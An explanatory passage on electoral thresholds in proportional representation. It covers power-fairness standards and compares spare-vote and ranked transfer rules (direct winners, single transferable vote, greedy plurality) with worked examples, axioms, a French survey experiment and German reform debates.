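Admitting the FDP would have halved the remaining gap in seats but barely changed the gap in power. These figures treat all coalitions as possible, including those with the AfD.

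A third standard concerns individual voters. It was developed for councils in which each member state has one representative, who votes as most people in that state want. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* calls such a system fair if every voter has the same influence on the council's decisions, whichever state they live in. If voters decide independently, the chance that one voter swings the vote in their state shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. In a state with four times as many voters, each has half the chance, so its representative needs twice the power to make up for it. This is Penrose's square-root law, which measures power with the Banzhaf index.

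The law depends on voters deciding independently. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) instead considers the case where policies lie on a line and each representative takes the position of the median voter at home. A voter's influence on that position is inversely proportional to the size of the population, so a state with four times as many people needs four times the power, measured by the Shapley value. If we treat parties like states, this second rule seems a better fit, because people who vote for the same party tend to think alike. It leads back to Laakso's standard of power in proportion to votes.

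By this standard, voters for the small party in the election with 48, 48 and 4 per cent have far too much influence without a threshold, as each has 12 times as much power as a voter for a large party. The threshold reduces the average gap, but it takes the small group from about eight times its fair share of the power to nothing, which is not much of an improvement.

Bannikova and colleagues' fairness measure belongs to another family of standards, which compare decisions with what most people want. A related measure, the majority deficit, also counts how many more voters were on the losing side than on the winning side. A decision opposed by 51 per cent of voters is therefore a smaller failure than one opposed by 70 per cent, whereas the fairness measure treats both as equally bad.

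### Letting voters name a second choice

Several of these standards conflict because a threshold both keeps a party out and discards its votes. A spare vote (*Ersatzstimme* in German) separates these effects by letting voters name a second party, which gets their vote if their first choice misses the threshold.

Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, study a general version, in which voters can rank as many parties as they like. A vote goes to the highest-ranked party that gets into parliament, and every party in parliament must have enough votes to meet the threshold after these transfers. That still leaves open which parties get in. Delemazure and colleagues compare three rules:

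- Direct winners only admits the parties that reach the threshold on first choices. All other votes then move to the highest-ranked of these parties.
- Single transferable vote removes the party with the fewest votes, passes its votes on to the next choices, and repeats this until every remaining party reaches the threshold.
- Greedy plurality starts with the party that has the most first choices and goes down the list. It admits each party if all the parties admitted so far would still reach the threshold, and otherwise skips it.

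The three rules can produce quite different parliaments. Suppose 100 people vote for a 100-seat parliament with a threshold of 5 votes, and their ballots are as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Later choices, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | none |
| 46 | B | none |
| 4 | C | A |
| 3 | D | E, A |
| 2 | E | D, C, B |

Under the usual rules, only A and B win seats, and the other nine votes are wasted. B has 46 of the 91 remaining votes and gets 51 seats.

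The "direct winners only" rule admits the same two parties, but the votes for C and D now go to A, and the votes for E go to B. A therefore has 52 votes and B has 48.

With the single transferable vote, E drops out first and its 2 votes move to D, which now has 5. C is then last with 4, so it drops out and its votes go to A. The remaining parties all meet the threshold, with 49 votes for A, 46 for B and 5 for D.

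Greedy plurality admits B and A, then considers C. E's two voters rank C above B, so they support C if it gets in, which gives it 6 votes and lets it pass. Adding D would take those two votes away and leave C with only 4, so the rule skips D. It skips E for the same reason. The final votes are 48 for A, 46 for B and 6 for C.

| Rule | Seats | Who has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | A 49, B 51 | B alone |
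| Direct winners only | A 52, B 48 | A alone |
| Single transferable vote | A 49, B 46, D 5 | any two parties |
| Greedy plurality | A 48, B 46, C 6 | any two parties |

In this example, the choice of rule decides who governs. If voters could name only two parties, as in most spare-vote proposals, C would no longer get E's votes, and greedy plurality would admit D instead, giving the same result as the single transferable vote.

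Real results would also depend on second choices. In Germany in 2025, if all the votes for lists without seats had moved to parties in parliament, the Union and the SPD would have needed about 38 per cent of them to keep their majority. They might have managed this with the FDP's voters, but probably not with the BSW's alone. In Israel in 2022, if the voters of Meretz and Balad had moved to other opponents of Netanyahu, and those of the Jewish Home to his allies, the two sides would have had about 60 seats each, instead of 64 for Netanyahu's side and 56 for his opponents.

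### What the three rules guarantee

Delemazure and colleagues compare the rules by checking which axioms, or general properties, each rule always satisfies. The table describes the main axioms in plain words.

| Property | Direct winners only | Single transferable vote | Greedy plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party with enough first choices always gets in | yes | yes | yes |
| No further party could get in with every party still reaching the threshold | no | no | yes |
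| If enough voters rank the same group of parties above all others, at least one of the group gets in | no | yes | no |
| Replacing a party with two that voters always rank side by side does not change which others get in | no | yes | no |
| A higher threshold never lets in a new party | yes | yes | no |
| A party never drops out because some voters rank it higher | yes | no | no |

The example illustrates the third property. Five voters put D and E in their top two places, which is enough support for one of these parties to win seats, but only the single transferable vote lets one of them do so.

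This rule can also exclude a party because some voters ranked it higher. Suppose there are 30 voters and the threshold is 13. Party D has 13 votes and C has 6. Another 5 voters rank A first and C second, 4 rank B first and A second, and 2 rank B first and C second. A drops out first, then B, and C collects enough of their votes to reach 13. Now suppose the last two voters put C first and B second. B drops out first, its votes move A ahead of C, and C drops out, losing its place in parliament.

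The direct-winners-only rule is the only one that always admits parties with enough first choices and is also consistent. A rule is consistent if a party that gets in with each of two separate electorates also gets in when the electorates are combined and their thresholds added. Apart from ties, the single transferable vote is the only rule that always admits parties with enough first choices and gives the same result at a higher threshold when parties that failed at a lower one are removed beforehand.

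No rule can guarantee that voters will not want to swap a party in parliament for one outside it. Suppose three voters rank the parties A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and the threshold is two votes. Only one party can get in. If it is A, two of the three voters would rather have C, and the same problem arises with B or C.

The fourth property in the table changes what happens when a party splits. If a party with 8 per cent splits into two parties of 4 per cent under a 5 per cent threshold, the usual rules exclude both. Under the single transferable vote, one is eliminated and its votes transfer to the other, which enters parliament with 8 per cent, provided the voters rank the two next to each other. The failed split no longer loses the party its seats, but the party still cannot become two players in parliament. Small parties would also have less need to form joint lists before an election,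 because their voters could combine their votes by ranking the parties together.

### The French experiment

Delemazure and colleagues tested the rules in a survey on France's June 2024 European election, which used national lists and a 5 per cent threshold. Seven of the 38 lists won seats, two of them with only about 5.5 per cent of the votes. Lists without seats received 12.1 per cent of the votes, down from 19.8 per cent in 2019.

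The researchers asked people how they would vote if they could name two lists, and then if they could rank as many as they liked. They also asked which list people had actually chosen or meant to choose. One sample had 3,046 volunteers recruited through social media and mailing lists, who were mostly young, left-wing and highly educated. The other had 1,000 paid participants from a survey company and resembled the French population more closely. The researchers weighted the answers so that each sample matched the election result. The table shows the percentage of voters who would have had no party in parliament.

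| Rule | Paid sample, two choices | Paid sample, full ranking | Volunteers, two choices | Volunteers, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 20.5 | 21.4 | 37.9 | 34.4 |
| Direct winners only | 10.8 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 3.2 |
| Single transferable vote | 9.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Greedy plurality | 9.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 2.3 |

The figures for first choices are much higher than the actual 12.1 per cent because people were more willing to put a small party first when they could also name other parties. In the paid sample, 5 to 6 per cent of participants gave their first choice to a smaller party than the one they had voted for, compared with 23 to 29 per cent of the volunteers. This suggests that tactical voting already saves many votes under the present system.

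In the paid sample, a simple spare vote with direct winners only would have reduced the share of unrepresented voters from 12.1 to 10.8 per cent. One reason the reduction was small is that about 40 per cent of the unrepresented voters in that sample named only one party. Letting people rank three parties achieved nearly all of the possible improvement in the paid sample, while volunteers needed to rank about five.

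The rules did not make parliament more fragmented. In the paid sample, the single transferable vote and greedy plurality admitted seven parties, as many as in the real election, and the direct-winners-only rule admitted six. One party close to 5 per cent had depended on tactical votes and fell short when people ranked their true favourites first. A spare vote can therefore keep a party out of parliament as well as help one in. Sweden's Liberals might face the same risk, since many of their votes in 2026 came from former Moderate voters.

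Participants in the survey had nothing at stake, and parties had not campaigned for second choices. Some paid participants seem to have answered carelessly, since about one in ten left the party they had voted for out of their ranking. The results still held when the researchers varied the threshold from 1 to 10 per cent and added random errors to the weights. An earlier German study, *Ersatzstimme statt personalisierter Verhältniswahl* (Graeb and Vetter), asked 828 people in 2017 how they would use a spare vote. It also found more support for small parties and fewer lost votes, but it combined voters' two ballots into one at the same time, so the spare vote may not explain the whole change.

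Delemazure and colleagues suggest that a country such as France could combine proportional representation with a threshold as high as 10 per cent if voters could rank parties. Few voters would go unrepresented, but many would be represented only by their second or third choice. Such a parliament would also have few parties, and a party's power usually matches its size less closely when there are few parties.

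### Would voters still vote tactically?

No reasonable rule of this kind can prevent all tactical voting. In the extreme case where a party needs every vote, only one party can get in, and choosing that party is the same as electing a single winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more possible winners, any such method either sometimes rewards dishonest voting or lets one voter decide everything.

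Some guarantees are possible in more ordinary situations. Under direct winners only, voters gain nothing by ranking dishonestly if their first or second choice is sure to get in, assuming they care only about which party represents them and how large its share is. Greedy plurality gives a weaker guarantee, that voters whose ballots can affect the entry of at most one party cannot lie to get represented by a party they like better. The single transferable vote offers neither guarantee, but a voter would need to know almost everyone else's ranking to exploit it.

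None of the rules stops people from lending a vote to a possible coalition partner. Suppose there are 13 voters and the threshold is 3. Parties A and B have 3 votes each, C has 5 and D has 2, and D's voters name no other party. A, B and C get in, and A and B together hold a majority, with 6 of the 11 votes that count. If one of C's voters puts D first, D gets in with 3 votes, and C and D together have 7 of 13 votes. Ranking may make this tactic more attractive, because the vote returns to C if D still fails. But D's supporters may well name C as their second choice, which would make the tactic less necessary.

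Thresholds can also let campaigners gain many seats by moving a few votes. In *How to Tamper with a Parliament*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) calculated the most effective way to move votes in real election data. When a rival was just above the threshold, moving 0.25 per cent of the votes could sometimes win a party an extra 4.4 or even 12.5 per cent of all seats. Pushing the rival below the threshold frees all of its seats, and the campaign's party takes a share of them.

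If excluded voters have a second choice, the freed seats are instead distributed according to those choices. Bredereck and colleagues prove that finding the best campaign is then NP-hard, whereas without second choices a fast method exists when the whole country votes as one constituency. As with splitting, we can conclude little from this hardness result about a country with ten parties. Second choices are also hard to predict, which is a more practical obstacle for the campaigner.

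### Practical objections

New Zealand's Independent Electoral Review considered the idea in 2023. Delemazure and colleagues report that it had strong support in the public consultation, but the review preferred to lower the threshold because a second choice would make voting more complicated. A lower threshold is simpler and gives small parties seats of their own, but it adds players to parliament. A spare vote under the direct-winners-only rule changes the sizes of the parties and leaves their number about the same.

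Counting is easy if voters can name only two parties. Each polling station can report its ballots for each combination of first and second choices before anyone knows which parties have passed the threshold. With 38 lists, as in France, there are 1,444 possible ballots, including those that name only one list. With three choices there are more than 52,000, so officials would need either to record every ballot electronically or to count in rounds. Close results would still cause disputes, because a party just below the threshold would lose its seats, as the BSW did, even if its supporters' votes went to other parties.

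Members of three German state parliaments proposed spare votes between 2013 and 2015, without success, and in 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution does not require them. A conference discussed the different versions in October 2022 and published its papers as *Mehr Demokratie dank Ersatzstimme*. Volt, a small pro-European party, included spare votes in its 2025 election programme. The governing parties were discussing electoral reform in 2026 but disagreed on several points, according to ntv's *Union macht Druck in Verhandlungen über neues Wahlrecht* (2026). One Union proposal would have given the strongest party an advantage in the distribution of seats.

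Others want to abolish the threshold. In Saxony-Anhalt, Milad Schubart proposed this partly because parties willing to compromise might narrowly miss 5 per cent, while obstructive ones were far above it. Otte (2026), in *Wahlrecht als der falsche Hebel*, replies that the constitution does not allow an electoral law to treat parties differently because of their politics or their willingness to compromise. Otte adds that the threshold exists precisely for situations where the number of small parties is growing. A spare vote would avoid the first objection, since it would treat the voters of every excluded party alike. It would not guarantee the outcome Schubart hopes for, because those voters could name any party second.
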